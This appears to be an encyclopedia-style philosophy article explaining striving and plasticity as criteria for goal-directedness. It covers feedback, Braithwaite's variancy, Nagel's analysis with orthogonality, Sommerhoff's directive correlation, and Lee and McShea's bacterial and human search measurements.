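# Striving and Plasticity as Criteria for Goal-Directedness

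## How goals differ from functions and intentions

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends toward a particular end, which philosophers call its goal. The end can be an object, such as a grub, or a condition, such as a steady temperature. Striving and plasticity are two criteria for identifying systems with goals. Roughly, a system strives if it has a non-random tendency to move toward a particular end or maintain it, and it is plastic if it can reach that end from different starting points and by different routes, including routes around obstacles. A system can meet both criteria without having a mind.

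A woodpecker hunts for grubs in a tree trunk, a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and a pendulum, after a push, swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it hangs still. Most people would say that the woodpecker has a goal and the pendulum has none, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses that pair to show how readily people sort such things. Much of the literature groups the thermostat with the woodpecker, which is harder to explain. They can't have life or thought in common, because the thermostat has neither. Reliably ending up in one state is not enough either, because the pendulum does that too, and this difficulty persisted throughout the debate. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, raises the same puzzle by asking what a falcon and a heat-seeking missile have in common that makes talk of a goal appropriate for both. Each pursues its target and gets past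 obstacles on the way.

### Why scientists distrusted talk of goals

Suppose the woodpecker drills at noon in order to eat a grub at five past. If "in order to" names a cause, the cause comes five minutes after its effect. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought this worry about backward causation was the main reason teleology, the study of ends and purposes, had fallen into disrepute. They complained that scientists had thrown out the study of purpose along with causes that come after their effects.

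The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out the biologist Ernst Mayr's four reasons for being suspicious of talk of goals. Two were backward causation and vitalism. Vitalists held that physical properties alone could not explain the goal-directed organisation of living things, so they added a vital force; late versions include Hans Driesch's "entelechy" and Henri Bergson's "élan vital". A force that only living things possess cannot explain a thermostat's behaviour. Mayr's other two reasons were that talk of goals credits mindless things with minds and that it conflicts with mechanistic explanation.

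There is a fairly good answer to the worry that explaining behavior by its goal makes a later event cause an earlier one. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that an explanation by an end does not imply that the end ever comes about. A knife can be for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. Similarly, a woodpecker can drill for a grub in a trunk that holds none, in which case there is no later meal to cause the drilling. The bird drills in the same way when the grub is there, so the meal presumably does not cause the drilling then either. Whatever moves the bird must already exist when it drills. Tugby grants that it remains a hard question what makes the unreached end the bird's goal.

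Biologists could not do without the vocabulary of goals, and some of them adopted a new term. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh complained of colleagues who would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could describe the direction without treating the end as a cause. The philosopher Boris Hennig notes that Pittendrigh raised the idea only in passing, but the term caught on. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) points out that its users did not all define it in the same way. Mayr, for example, tied it to processes guided by an evolved program. The term allowed biologists to deny that evolution itself has a direction while accepting that the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways.

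Coining a new word does not settle which systems it applies to. That required a criterion that covered people, animals and machines and cited only ordinary causes. As Bedau describes the appeal of such a criterion, goal-directedness would become a normal feature of the natural world that could be described quantitatively, without anthropomorphism or causes in the future.

Tugby objects that explaining the thermostat's goal by an engineer's intention explains one teleological notion by another, because an intention already aims at an end. On the approach he describes, a designer's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a device to have a goal. A device that came together by accident could still regulate a temperature, and a weapon could home in on people its designer never meant to harm.

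### Goal and function

The function of a part or a behaviour is what it is for. The function of the bimetallic strip in a thermostat is to gauge temperature, while the goal of keeping the room at 20°C belongs to the whole device. Some things have functions but no goals. Okasha remarks that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only activities, processes and the systems that carry them out can have goals. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that functions depend on goals, so that shivering has a function because it contributes to the body's goal of staying at about 37°C. Anyone who takes that view cannot define goals in terms of functions without arguing in a circle.

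Functions and goals are easiest to confuse in behaviour. The function of a bird's courtship dance is to attract mates, and that also seems to be its goal. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behaviour's function and goal can nevertheless differ. His example was freshwater plankton, which change their depth in the water over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial light, he wrote, can establish that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. He took its function to be maintaining a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. If the plankton follow a lamp while the oxygen level stays the same, their movement is tracking light rather than oxygen.

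Wright was partly wrong about the biology. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue for the plankton's daily movement, but he considers oxygen an unlikely benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the movement keeps the plankton away from predators. Wright's philosophical point still holds, since natural selection can favour a behaviour for one result while the behaviour tracks another result that usually accompanies it.

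Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further suggestion that the function can be a consequence of the goal. Suppose that a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, and *g* brings about a benefit *c*:

*b → g → c*

If *c* helps the organism to survive, then so does *g*, because *g* brings about *c*. So *g* could equally be called the function, and the choice between them is partly a matter of convention. Separating goal from function cleanly therefore requires two results that occur together without one causing the other. The plankton example may not meet this standard. If dim water protects the plankton because predators cannot see them in it, then dim light helps cause their safety, and by Okasha's own argument it could also count as the function.

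Evolutionary biologists often deliberately describe a behaviour's function as if it were the animal's goal. They say, for example, that female rats kill malformed offspring because they do not want to waste resources on them, or that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks the bee does not really want anything, and he reads such sentences as metaphors for the behaviour's evolutionary function.

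### Goal and intention

An agent that acts on an intention must represent an end and act to bring it about. Mayr called such action "purposive behaviour" and thought it common among mammals and birds as well as people, but he treated it as only one kind of goal-directed behaviour. In his sense, a salmon returning to its natal stream has a goal whether or not it represents the stream. Psychologists and students of animal cognition tend to use "goal-directed" more strictly, for action that stems from a mental representation of the outcome. On this stricter usage, an insect that flies toward light by instinct has no goal, although it does on Mayr's and Nagel's accounts.

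Clever-looking behaviour is poor evidence of an intention. *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, will detour round an obstacle to reach its prey, even though it loses sight of the prey on the way, and it appears to scan the ground carefully before setting off. Okasha cites Louise Barrett's account of experiments which found that the spider picks its direction from moment to moment, using a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The spider still has the goal of reaching its prey, but it does not plan a route.

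Even in deliberate human action, the intention leaves much of the movement unspecified. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a person who decides to drink from a glass does not command particular muscles to contract to a certain degree in a certain order. The person selects the purpose and the movement follows. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. If so, it ought to have a mechanism, and they had in mind one that engineers already built into machines.

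### Negative feedback

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. If the thermostat is set to 20°C and the room cools to 19°C, the strip bends far enough to close an electrical contact, which switches on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back, and at about 20°C the contact opens and the heater stops. If somebody opens a window, the room warms more slowly, so the contact stays closed and the heater runs for longer.

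This is feedback because the system's output (heat) returns as an input to the switch that controls it. It is negative because the correction opposes the error. If the error is the room's temperature minus the set temperature, an error of −1 degree turns on the heating, which raises the error toward zero, and near zero the heating stops. Positive feedback adds to the original signal instead of correcting it, as when an amplifier returns part of its output with the same sign as its input. A heater on a timer gets no feedback from the room, so it runs from six to eight whether the window is open or shut.

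Every cause in the thermostat's loop comes before its effect. The contact closes because the room is at 19°C now, not because it will reach 20°C in fifteen minutes.

People built such devices long before anyone had a theory of them. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of the ancient engineer Ktesibios, which needed a constant water level in a vessel so that the water would flow out at a constant rate. Ktesibios regulated the level in much the same way as a modern flush toilet does. The theory came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the 1943 paper grew from Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

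Rosenblueth and colleagues reached their proposal by dividing behaviour into successively narrower kinds. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. A pendulum swinging after a push also seems to be passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands move toward no final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since it can be fired at random, but a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does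 next.

Later writers usually remember "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" as proposing that purposive behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The paper does state that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but a few lines later it describes purposeful behaviour that has none. In one example, a frog strikes at a fly so fast that no signal from its eye could correct the strike once it has begun. One can partly reconcile the two statements, because the frog sees the fly before it strikes, and the paper requires only some signals from the goal at some time. But a signal that comes only before the strike cannot help the frog if the fly then moves. This reading also fails to account for another example, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light.

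Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that one analysis could apply to both bodies and machines came from cases where feedback fails. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot. If each overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, show a similar pattern. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy supports a shared mechanism in this sort of movement, but it does not show that everything with a goal works this way. Mayr denied that everything with a goal does, arguing that a process is goal-directed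 because of the program that sets it going, and that feedback improves the precision with which it reaches its endpoint.

The proposal also does little to clarify what a goal is. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and feedback does not make it more precise, because one must already have identified a goal to call something an error. They also chose to examine only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation. In 1953, Nagel asked whether one can define goal-directedness by how a system behaves and is organised, without assuming that it has a goal.

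## Striving and plasticity as marks of behaviour

An observer can record where a system goes and what happens when something gets in its way without knowing how the system works. From this record, the observer can identify both striving, the non-random tendency toward one end, and plasticity, the capacity to reach an end in more than one way.

A system can strive without being plastic. A wind-up toy that runs along a groove into a box heads for the same place every time, but a pencil laid across the groove stops it for good. A system can also be plastic without striving. A mouse that wanders round an empty barn, with no preference for any part of it, can reach the north corner from anywhere and will walk round a bucket placed in its way. But it can reach the other three corners just as easily, so nothing in its movements makes the north corner its goal.

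### Striving without awareness

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell wrote in 1945 that an organism strives to stay in existence and to reach its normal completed form (republished by the Nature Institute as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, Russell 2018). He thought that this striving is not usually conscious and that the organism seldom foresees the end. Words such as "effort" and "urge" made him uneasy because they belong to human psychology, but he agreed with the botanist Agnes Arber that biologists had no other words for how a plant works toward an end.

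In one of his examples, a mammal that has had a haemorrhage makes new red blood cells until their number is back to normal, and a mammal that has been transfused with extra blood destroys the surplus cells. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the lost blood, the rabbit does neither. The response seems to depend on how far the number of cells is from normal, and the rabbit is unaware of that number.

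Russell held that only living things strive, and that the goal of an activity somehow helps to determine it, though he admitted that he did not know how. The criterion of striving keeps the pattern he described but drops both claims. By this criterion, a thermostat strives to keep a room at 20°C.

Striving does not require success. A salmon at a waterfall leaps repeatedly until it clears the fall or drops back exhausted, and it is striving in both cases. The word "non-random" adds the condition of a statistical bias. If something moves at random along a line, about half of its moves will bring it closer to any given point on the line. If 52 per cent of its moves bring it closer, it may be biased toward that point, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of moves. A fair coin gives 52 or more heads in 100 tosses nearly two times in five. In 25,000 tosses, 52 per cent heads would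 be more than six standard errors above chance.

The surroundings also affect how often a behaviour would occur by chance. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, point out that a bacterium near the edge of a dish will tend to move toward food in the middle whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge leaves it few other places to go. To count as striving, it must move toward the food more often than it would from the same spot if the food did not attract it.

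Counting moves can still mislead, because a system on a detour moves away from its end for a while. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) gives an extreme case, a stone that falls toward the centre of the Earth but every five seconds jumps 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance to the Moon. Between jumps it moves toward the Earth, but if it has a goal at all, the goal is the Moon. Kodaj uses the stone against John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan's proposal that a thing is directed toward an end if at each moment it takes the path that brings it there fastest. The example is physically impossible, but it shows why one has to judge a bias over the whole journey.

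### Braithwaite's definition of plasticity

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined plasticity by the conditions under which a system attains its goal. What a system does next depends on its present state and on the conditions it meets. Given both, a chain of causes and effects follows, and in some cases the chain ends in the goal. Braithwaite called the range of conditions for which it does so the "variancy". If *s* is the starting state and *G* is the goal, one can write the variancy as a set:

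*V(s, G) = {c : starting from s under conditions c, the causal chain ends in G}*

The behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member. The goal appears in the definition only as the last event in a chain of ordinary causes, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

For example, an animal stands at the south-west corner of a square, with food at the north-east corner. A path runs along each side, and each path is either open or blocked, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of conditions. The animal can go north and then east, or east and then north. Each route is open in four of the sixteen sets, and both are open in one, so the animal can reach the food in 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

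An animal that can only go north and then east will arrive in four conditions. One that goes east if the northward path is blocked at the start, but never turns back, will arrive in six. It fails if the northward path is open but leads to a blocked one. An animal that turns back from dead ends will arrive in seven, the most possible for any animal confined to the paths.

These numbers, like any figure for plasticity, depend on which conditions one chooses to list. If the animal can start at any of the three corners without food, there are 48 combinations of start and blockage, and the animal that turns back arrives in 25 of them. Its success rate rises from 44 to 52 per cent, although the animal has not changed.

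Braithwaite's definition also measures plasticity by the number of conditions in which the end is reached, not the number of routes to it. A bulldozer that always goes north and then east, breaking through any barrier, reaches its destination by the same route in all sixteen conditions. It therefore counts as more plastic than the animal that finds its way round barriers. This is an odd result if plasticity means having several ways to reach an end, although the bulldozer does cope with obstacles.

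A large variancy also doesn't rule out aimless wandering. An animal that chooses at random among the open paths at every corner, and stops if it comes across the food, will also arrive in all seven conditions that allow it, given enough time. With all four paths open, it needs four moves on average, whereas an animal that goes straight there needs two. Lee and McShea make a similar point about random walks in one and two dimensions, where the walker always reaches the goal eventually unless a boundary or a repelling force gets in the way. They conclude that the useful question is how long the journey takes. One could also set a time limit, or require the animal to strive toward the food as well as be able to reach it.

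### Plasticity and persistence

In 1977, Ernest Nagel distinguished plasticity from persistence. As Bedau reports his definitions, behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to prevent the goal. The two overlap, since a system often adjusts to a threat by taking another path. Bedau restates the distinction in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its goal state, and restoring forces, which bring it back. The system is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction, and persistent if they eventually balance the deflecting forces.

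Russell had used "persistency" in a less demanding sense, to mean that an animal which has not reached its goal usually keeps going, though it may do so unintelligently. A pair of sparrows built a nest in the gutter of his house, and each time it was swept away they built another in the same place. He contrasted such repetition with the varied efforts of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that lives in a tube, attached to a surface. If a stream of fine particles irritates it, it first bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beating of its cilia, the hairs that draw water toward it, and then contracts into the tube. After ten or fifteen minutes of repeated contractions, it breaks its attachment and swims off. *Stentor* sometimes reverses its cilia before it bends.

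More recent authors again draw the boundary between persistence and plasticity differently. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea call a system persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance and plastic if it can find that course from different starting points. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls a system persistent if it reaches its goal by keeping to its course despite disturbances and plastic if it reaches its goal by changing course. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama combine compensation and alternative strategies in one criterion, and list persistence separately among the ways in which an activity can properly end or fail to end.

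| Author | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Trying other methods if one fails; reaching the same goal from different beginnings | Continuing to act while the goal is unreached, with or without a change of method |
| Braithwaite | Reaching the goal under more than one set of conditions | — |
| Nagel | Reaching the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions | Adjusting to whatever threatens to prevent the goal |
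| Bedau | Restoring forces of various strengths and directions | Restoring forces that eventually balance deflecting ones |
| Babcock and McShea | Finding the course from different starting points | Returning to the course after a disturbance |
| Fulda | Changing course to allow for a disturbance | Keeping to the course despite a disturbance |
| Barandiaran and Rama | Compensation and alternative strategies, in one criterion | Continuing in a way that is sensitive to the goal |

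Different authors can classify the same behaviour differently. A dung beetle with a ball of dung leaves the pile in a straight line, which gets it away from other beetles that might steal the ball. If an obstacle turns it back toward the pile and it then resumes its course, Babcock and McShea call it persistent. For Fulda, a beetle that changes course to get round a stone displays plasticity. Nagel could use both terms, since the beetle responds to a threat by taking another path. They may all agree about what the beetle does. When striving and plasticity are the only criteria, plasticity has to cover compensation for obstacles as well as different starting points.

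### Why one success proves little

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, observes that one trip across a city doesn't show whether a car is self-driving. To establish that the car directs itself to the destination, one would have to start it from many places and vary the traffic. Similarly, nobody could tell the wind-up toy, the aimless animal and the animal that turns back from dead ends apart from a single arrival, because each can arrive once.

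Samengo describes the general pattern as a mapping of many initial states onto few final ones, which reduces entropy. If all the paths in the square are open and the animal is equally likely to start at any corner, including the one with the food, specifying where it starts takes two bits of information. Specifying where it finishes takes none if it always ends at the food. A single trip has only one start and one finish, so it doesn't show this reduction.

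Striving and plasticity both concern what a system would do if circumstances were different. In Fulda's example, a cheetah follows a gazelle that runs straight, but would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. In general, if reaching the goal had required a different action, the system would have performed it, other things being equal. An observer cannot see the turns the cheetah did not need to make, but can test the claim by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same and recording whether the behaviour changes to suit.

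Such tests can also show where a capacity fails. Dung beetles steer by polarised light in the sky, and Babcock and McShea cite experiments in which researchers fitted the beetles with shields that blocked their view overhead. The shielded beetles could not navigate away from the pile. Someone who had only watched beetles scramble over stones on a clear day would have seen plasticity without learning that it depended on the light.

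A single failure is no more informative than a single success, because in nine of the sixteen conditions in the square, an animal never reaches the food even if it turns back from every dead end.

Striving and plasticity both come in degrees. A bias toward an end can be slight or strong, and the animals in the square arrive under four, six or seven conditions. Lee and McShea complain that philosophers had treated goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks, and they set out to measure it.

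### Measuring bias and directness

Lee and McShea define persistence as the return to a course after a disturbance. But the number they calculate is the system's bias toward the goal from wherever it happens to be, which makes it a measure of striving:

*P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)*

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion of moves toward the goal expected by chance. On an open line *R* is 0.5, so a system that makes 52 per cent of its moves toward the goal scores (0.52 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.04. A system that always moves toward the goal scores 1. *R* accounts for edges and other constraints. In a corner where every available move leads toward the goal, *R* is 1 and the score is undefined, because such moves are not evidence of a bias.

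To measure plasticity, they record how far each system starts from the goal and how long a path it takes to get there. They then plot the median path length against the starting distance and find the slope *S* of the line that fits best:

*Q = 1/S*

If a system heads straight for the goal, each extra unit of distance adds one unit of path, so *Q* is 1. If each extra unit of distance adds five units of path, *Q* is 0.2. *Q* therefore measures directness, but it does not account for how many routes a system could use or how many kinds of obstacle it could get round, so it captures only part of what Nagel and Braithwaite meant by plasticity.

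Lee and McShea first applied the formulas to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. They noted each bacterium's position every half second, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into bands, each of which supplied roughly 25,000 moves. In all but the two end bands, where they suspected a sampling bias, between 51.5 and 52.6 per cent of moves went toward the higher concentration, and the persistence scores ran from 0.03 to 0.05. For plasticity, they drew an imaginary goal line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.40 with the line in one position, which gives *Q* = 0.71, and 1.99 with the line further up the gradient, which gives *Q* = 0.50.

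In their other demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger and moving along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. Each search began at the centre, and the experimenters moved the source between runs. Over 40 runs, the subject first felt the heat at an average distance of 3.9 grid units, or about ten centimetres. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four units of the source. From four to twelve units it was between 0.09 and 0.26, partly because the subject avoided the edges and covered new ground systematically. Between twelve and fourteen units it fell below zero, but this result was based on only 18 moves. The slope for plasticity was 5.67, so *Q* was 0.18.

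The bacteria therefore had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea warn against reading this as a comparison of the two species, because the tasks were so different. But they do take it as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and therefore that goal-directedness has at least two components.

The bacterial scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. If a system moves along a line in equal steps with a constant bias *P*, each step brings it closer by an average of *P* step lengths. Covering a distance *d* then takes *d/P* steps on average, so the slope is 1/*P* and *Q* is *P*. With a bias of 0.04, the bacteria should have had a *Q* of about 0.04, but the measured values were more than ten times higher. Some of the gap may come from unequal moves or from the use of medians. Some probably comes from leaving out the bacteria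 that never reached the line, since those that arrived while the camera was running are likely to have taken short paths. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but doubt that it distorts the slope.

The person's *Q*, however, was probably too low because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but counted the path in steps along the grid. To reach a source four units east and four units north, even a perfect searcher needs eight steps to cover a straight-line distance of 5.7 units.

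They use a thought experiment to argue more convincingly that persistence and plasticity are independent. One person always has the goal in mind but zigzags toward it, so nearly every move brings her slightly closer. Another mostly drifts aimlessly but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal. The zigzagger has high persistence and low plasticity, and the drifter has the opposite. The difference depends on some moves making more progress than others, since *P* counts a tiny gain and a long dash alike.

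Neither score can identify a goal-directed system. Lee and McShea propose no threshold and leave open whether one exists. Their formulas do not apply to flight from something, so they cannot be used to score the dung beetle leaving its pile. Someone must also specify the goal before calculating either score. Lee and McShea placed the bacteria's first goal line arbitrarily, and nothing in the channel marked it as a place where the bacteria would stop.

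## Nagel's analysis of goal-directed systems

Lee and McShea's scores describe a system's track, but two systems can produce the same track for different reasons. Nagel analyzes what happens inside the system. He specifies how its parts must respond to one another for the system to keep or regain a state that a change in one part would otherwise end. He published this analysis in 1953 as "Teleological Explanation and Teleological Systems" and, according to Beckner (1967), later revised and enlarged it for *The structure of science* (1961).

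The 1961 version appears in a chapter on organismic biology, a movement whose members rejected vital forces but also denied that physics and chemistry could fully account for living things. Nagel rejected the argument, sometimes made by defenders of biology's independence, that biology needs its own form of explanation because it studies goal-directed systems. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), his former student Patrick Suppes reports him arguing that physicists can put even classical mechanics into teleological language. A thrown ball, for instance, follows the path between two points that minimises a quantity called the action, but nobody infers that the ball is trying to minimise it. If Nagel could define goal-directedness without words such as "goal" or "purpose", explanations of goal-directed behaviour would have the same structure as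 explanations in physics.

### A state and the parts that maintain it

The analysis begins with a system *S* and a state *G* that *S* is in or could be in. Suppose for now that the surroundings stay constant. *S* has several parts, whose conditions jointly determine whether *S* is in *G*. Suppose one part then changes enough to take *S* out of *G* unless other parts also change. If *S* is goal-directed with respect to *G*, this change causes changes in other parts that keep *S* in *G* or return it to *G*. *S* must respond this way to a range of changes, not just one.

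With three parts whose conditions are *a*, *b* and *c*, one can write *Γ* for the set of combinations in which *G* holds. The system starts inside the set, a change in *a* takes it outside, and changes in *b* or *c* bring it back:

*(a, b, c) ∈ Γ → (a′, b, c) ∉ Γ → (a′, b′, c′) ∈ Γ*

If the response is fast enough, the system skips the middle step and *G* never lapses.

To illustrate with arbitrary numbers, suppose that *G* holds when *a + b + c* is between 9 and 11 inclusive. The system starts at (3, 3, 4), where the sum is 10. Then *a* rises to 6. If nothing else changed, the sum would be 13 and *G* would end. If *b* stays at 3, *c* has to fall from 4 to 2 or 1, which brings the sum to 11 or 10.

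How large a change the system can withstand depends on how far its parts can move. Let *b* take whole-number values from 2 to 4 and *c* from 1 to 6. Their sum can then be anything from 3 to 10, so between them they can compensate for any whole-number value of *a* from 0 to 8. If *a* reaches 9, the total is at least 12 whatever *b* and *c* do. The range is narrower if only one of them responds:

| Parts that respond | Whole-number values of *a* for which *G* can hold |
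|---|---|
| Neither (*b* stays at 3 and *c* at 4) | 2 to 4 |
| Only *b* | 1 to 5 |
| Only *c* | 0 to 7 |
| Both | 0 to 8 |

The number of ways to compensate also varies with *a*. Of the eighteen combinations of *b* and *c*, nine keep the system in *G* when *a* is 3, six when *a* is 6, and one when *a* is 8. A system near the limit of what it can withstand may therefore have lost most of its plasticity while still in its goal state.

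### Compensation that the system produces

Compensation is therefore possible, but something in the system must also make it happen. Two hypothetical systems with the same parts and ranges illustrate this. In the first, whenever the sum exceeds 11, *c* falls by one unit at a time until the sum is back in range. If *c* reaches 1 while the sum is still above 11, *b* begins to fall. Whenever the sum drops below 9, *c* and *b* rise in the same order. After *a* jumps to 6, this system passes through (6, 3, 3), where the sum is 12, and stops at (6, 3, 2).

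In the second system, the three parts are unconnected and drift at random. It may also arrive at (6, 3, 2). With *a* ranging from 0 to 8, there are 162 possible combinations, and *G* holds in 53 of them, so if all are equally likely, the second system will be in *G* about a third of the time. It still isn't goal-directed with respect to *G*, because its changes in *b* and *c* don't depend on changes in *a*.

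Suppose a technician watches the second system and turns *c* down by hand whenever the sum is too high. The three parts alone still do not compensate for anything, but a larger system that includes the technician does. One has to decide where a system's boundary lies before asking whether the system is goal-directed.

The analysis also excludes things that are merely sturdy. A granite boulder keeps its shape in the rain, but it compensates for nothing, since the rain would not have changed its shape anyway. This helps with the bulldozer, which scored well on Braithwaite's definition because it breaks through every barrier. On Nagel's analysis, breaking through a barrier counts as goal-directed only if the barrier would have stopped the bulldozer without some change in its parts, such as an increase in the fuel reaching the engine.

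The surroundings can also vary, as when somebody opens a window in a room with a thermostat. Let *e* stand for their contribution, so that *G* holds when *a + b + c + e* lies between 9 and 11. If *e* rises from 0 to 3 while *a* stays at 3, *b* and *c* must compensate by the same amount as when *a* rose to 6. They can compensate for any whole-number value of *a + e* from −1 to 8.

From this alone, an observer cannot tell which state to substitute for *G*. Beckner thought the apparent circularity was harmless, because an observer can identify a goal by successive approximations. The observer notices behaviour that looks persistent, guesses its goal, and checks whether the behaviour is sensitive to conditions that affect whether that goal is reached. If it is not, the observer revises the guess. Beckner remarked that a pilot who sees a rocket follow him through every evasive turn would rightly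 have no doubt about its goal.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Nagel took one of his requirements from George Sommerhoff, whose *Analytical Biology* (1950) had tried to say precisely what it is for separate processes to fit together so as to reach a goal. Sommerhoff called the relation "directive correlation". Beckner explains it with a device that automatically keeps pointing at a moving target. The two variables are the position of the target and the direction of the device, and the goal state is that the device points at the target. They are directively correlated if they meet these conditions:

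1. The variables are independent, in that any position of the target is compatible with any direction of the device.
2. An earlier value of a steering variable, which Sommerhoff called the "coenetic" variable, helps to cause the present values of both.
3. It causes them in such a way that the two values together are sufficient for the goal state.

Here the steering variable is the target's earlier position. Suppose a target crosses the sky at a steady 5 degrees per second and is now at a bearing of 40 degrees. In one second it will be at 45 degrees, and the device, which has registered the target's bearing and speed, will also point to 45 degrees. If the target had been at 60 degrees, both would have ended up at 65. Yet the device could have been pointing at 10 degrees while the target was at 45, for example if its mount had jammed.

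Sommerhoff's definition of purposive behaviour also required the steering variable to be one of the two correlated variables, as it is in this example. In the three-part illustration, the earlier value of *a* can also act as the steering variable. It helps determine the present values of both *a* and *c*, which together keep the sum in range.

The independence condition is meant to exclude cases such as a river. A river persists in reaching the sea and detours round obstacles, but hardly anyone would call the sea its goal. According to Beckner, the terrain fixes the river's course, so the two are not independent variables. The device can point the wrong way and then correct itself, whereas a river does not start uphill and then change course. Beckner admitted that Sommerhoff's analysis had difficulties, but he thought the general approach undoubtedly correct. He also took it as a reason to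 expect that a purposive system will use information about its surroundings and depend on some specialised physical connection, such as a circuit.

### The requirement of independent variables

In 1977 Nagel called his own version of the condition orthogonality. As Bedau reports it, any value of one variable governing a goal-directed system must, within certain limits, be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

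In the illustration, this means that all 162 combinations must be possible, including the 109 in which *G* fails. If a law of nature instead always made *c* equal to 7 − *a*, while *b* stayed at 3, the sum would be 10 whatever happened to *a*. But the combination (6, 3, 4), in which *a* has risen and *c* has not yet responded, would be impossible. No change in *a* could make *G* fail, so *c* would have nothing to compensate for.

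In 1976, Andrew Woodfield objected to Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent. A working goal-directed system compensates by making its variables depend on one another, and if *c* always falls when *a* rises, it is hard to see how the two can be independent. Nagel replied the following year that the variables need only be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about.

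Nagel's example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread further apart as the engine speeds up. A linkage from the arms to the steam valve then reduces the supply of steam, and the engine slows down. The engine's speed and the spread of the arms vary together only while the governor is connected to the engine. No known law of nature ties one to the other, so without that connection any speed is compatible with any spread. Nagel concluded that the steam engine with its governor is goal-directed with respect to a certain speed of rotation. He added that one could not describe the system this way if the relation between the arms and the speed were itself a law of nature.

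The reply rests on a distinction between what the laws of nature guarantee everywhere and what they guarantee only because a person or natural selection has arranged parts in a certain way. This distinction resolves the apparent contradiction, because two variables can be independent under the laws of nature and still depend on each other in a particular machine. Whether it also excludes marbles in bowls is disputed.

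### Water in the blood

Nagel returned to goal-directed processes in the first of his John Dewey Lectures, given at Columbia University in March 1977. He now called his position the "system-property view", which holds that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. Plasticity and persistence became the two main marks of goal-directedness, and orthogonality was a further requirement.

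His main example was the regulation of water in human blood, which he simplified from the physiologist Walter Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body*. The water content stays at about 90 per cent. (This figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood, better than whole blood, which contains less water.) In Bedau's still simpler version, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks a large glass of water, the kidneys remove more and the muscles release less. If the person sweats heavily, the opposite happens.

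For example, 100 grams of blood might contain 90 grams of water. Adding 10 grams of water would raise the water content to 90.9 per cent, and removing 10 grams would lower it to 88.9 per cent. The kidneys and muscles must together offset the change, but how much each contributes doesn't affect the final result.

The process is plastic because it can reach 90 per cent from above or below, and with different contributions from the two organs. It is persistent because the organs adjust to drinking and sweating, which would otherwise move the blood away from that level. Their rates also seem independent in Nagel's sense, since no law of nature by itself ties how much water the muscles release to how much the kidneys remove. According to Bedau, only the concentration of water in the blood directly controls either rate. The concentration therefore acts much like Sommerhoff's steering variable,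 and neither organ has to detect what the other is doing.

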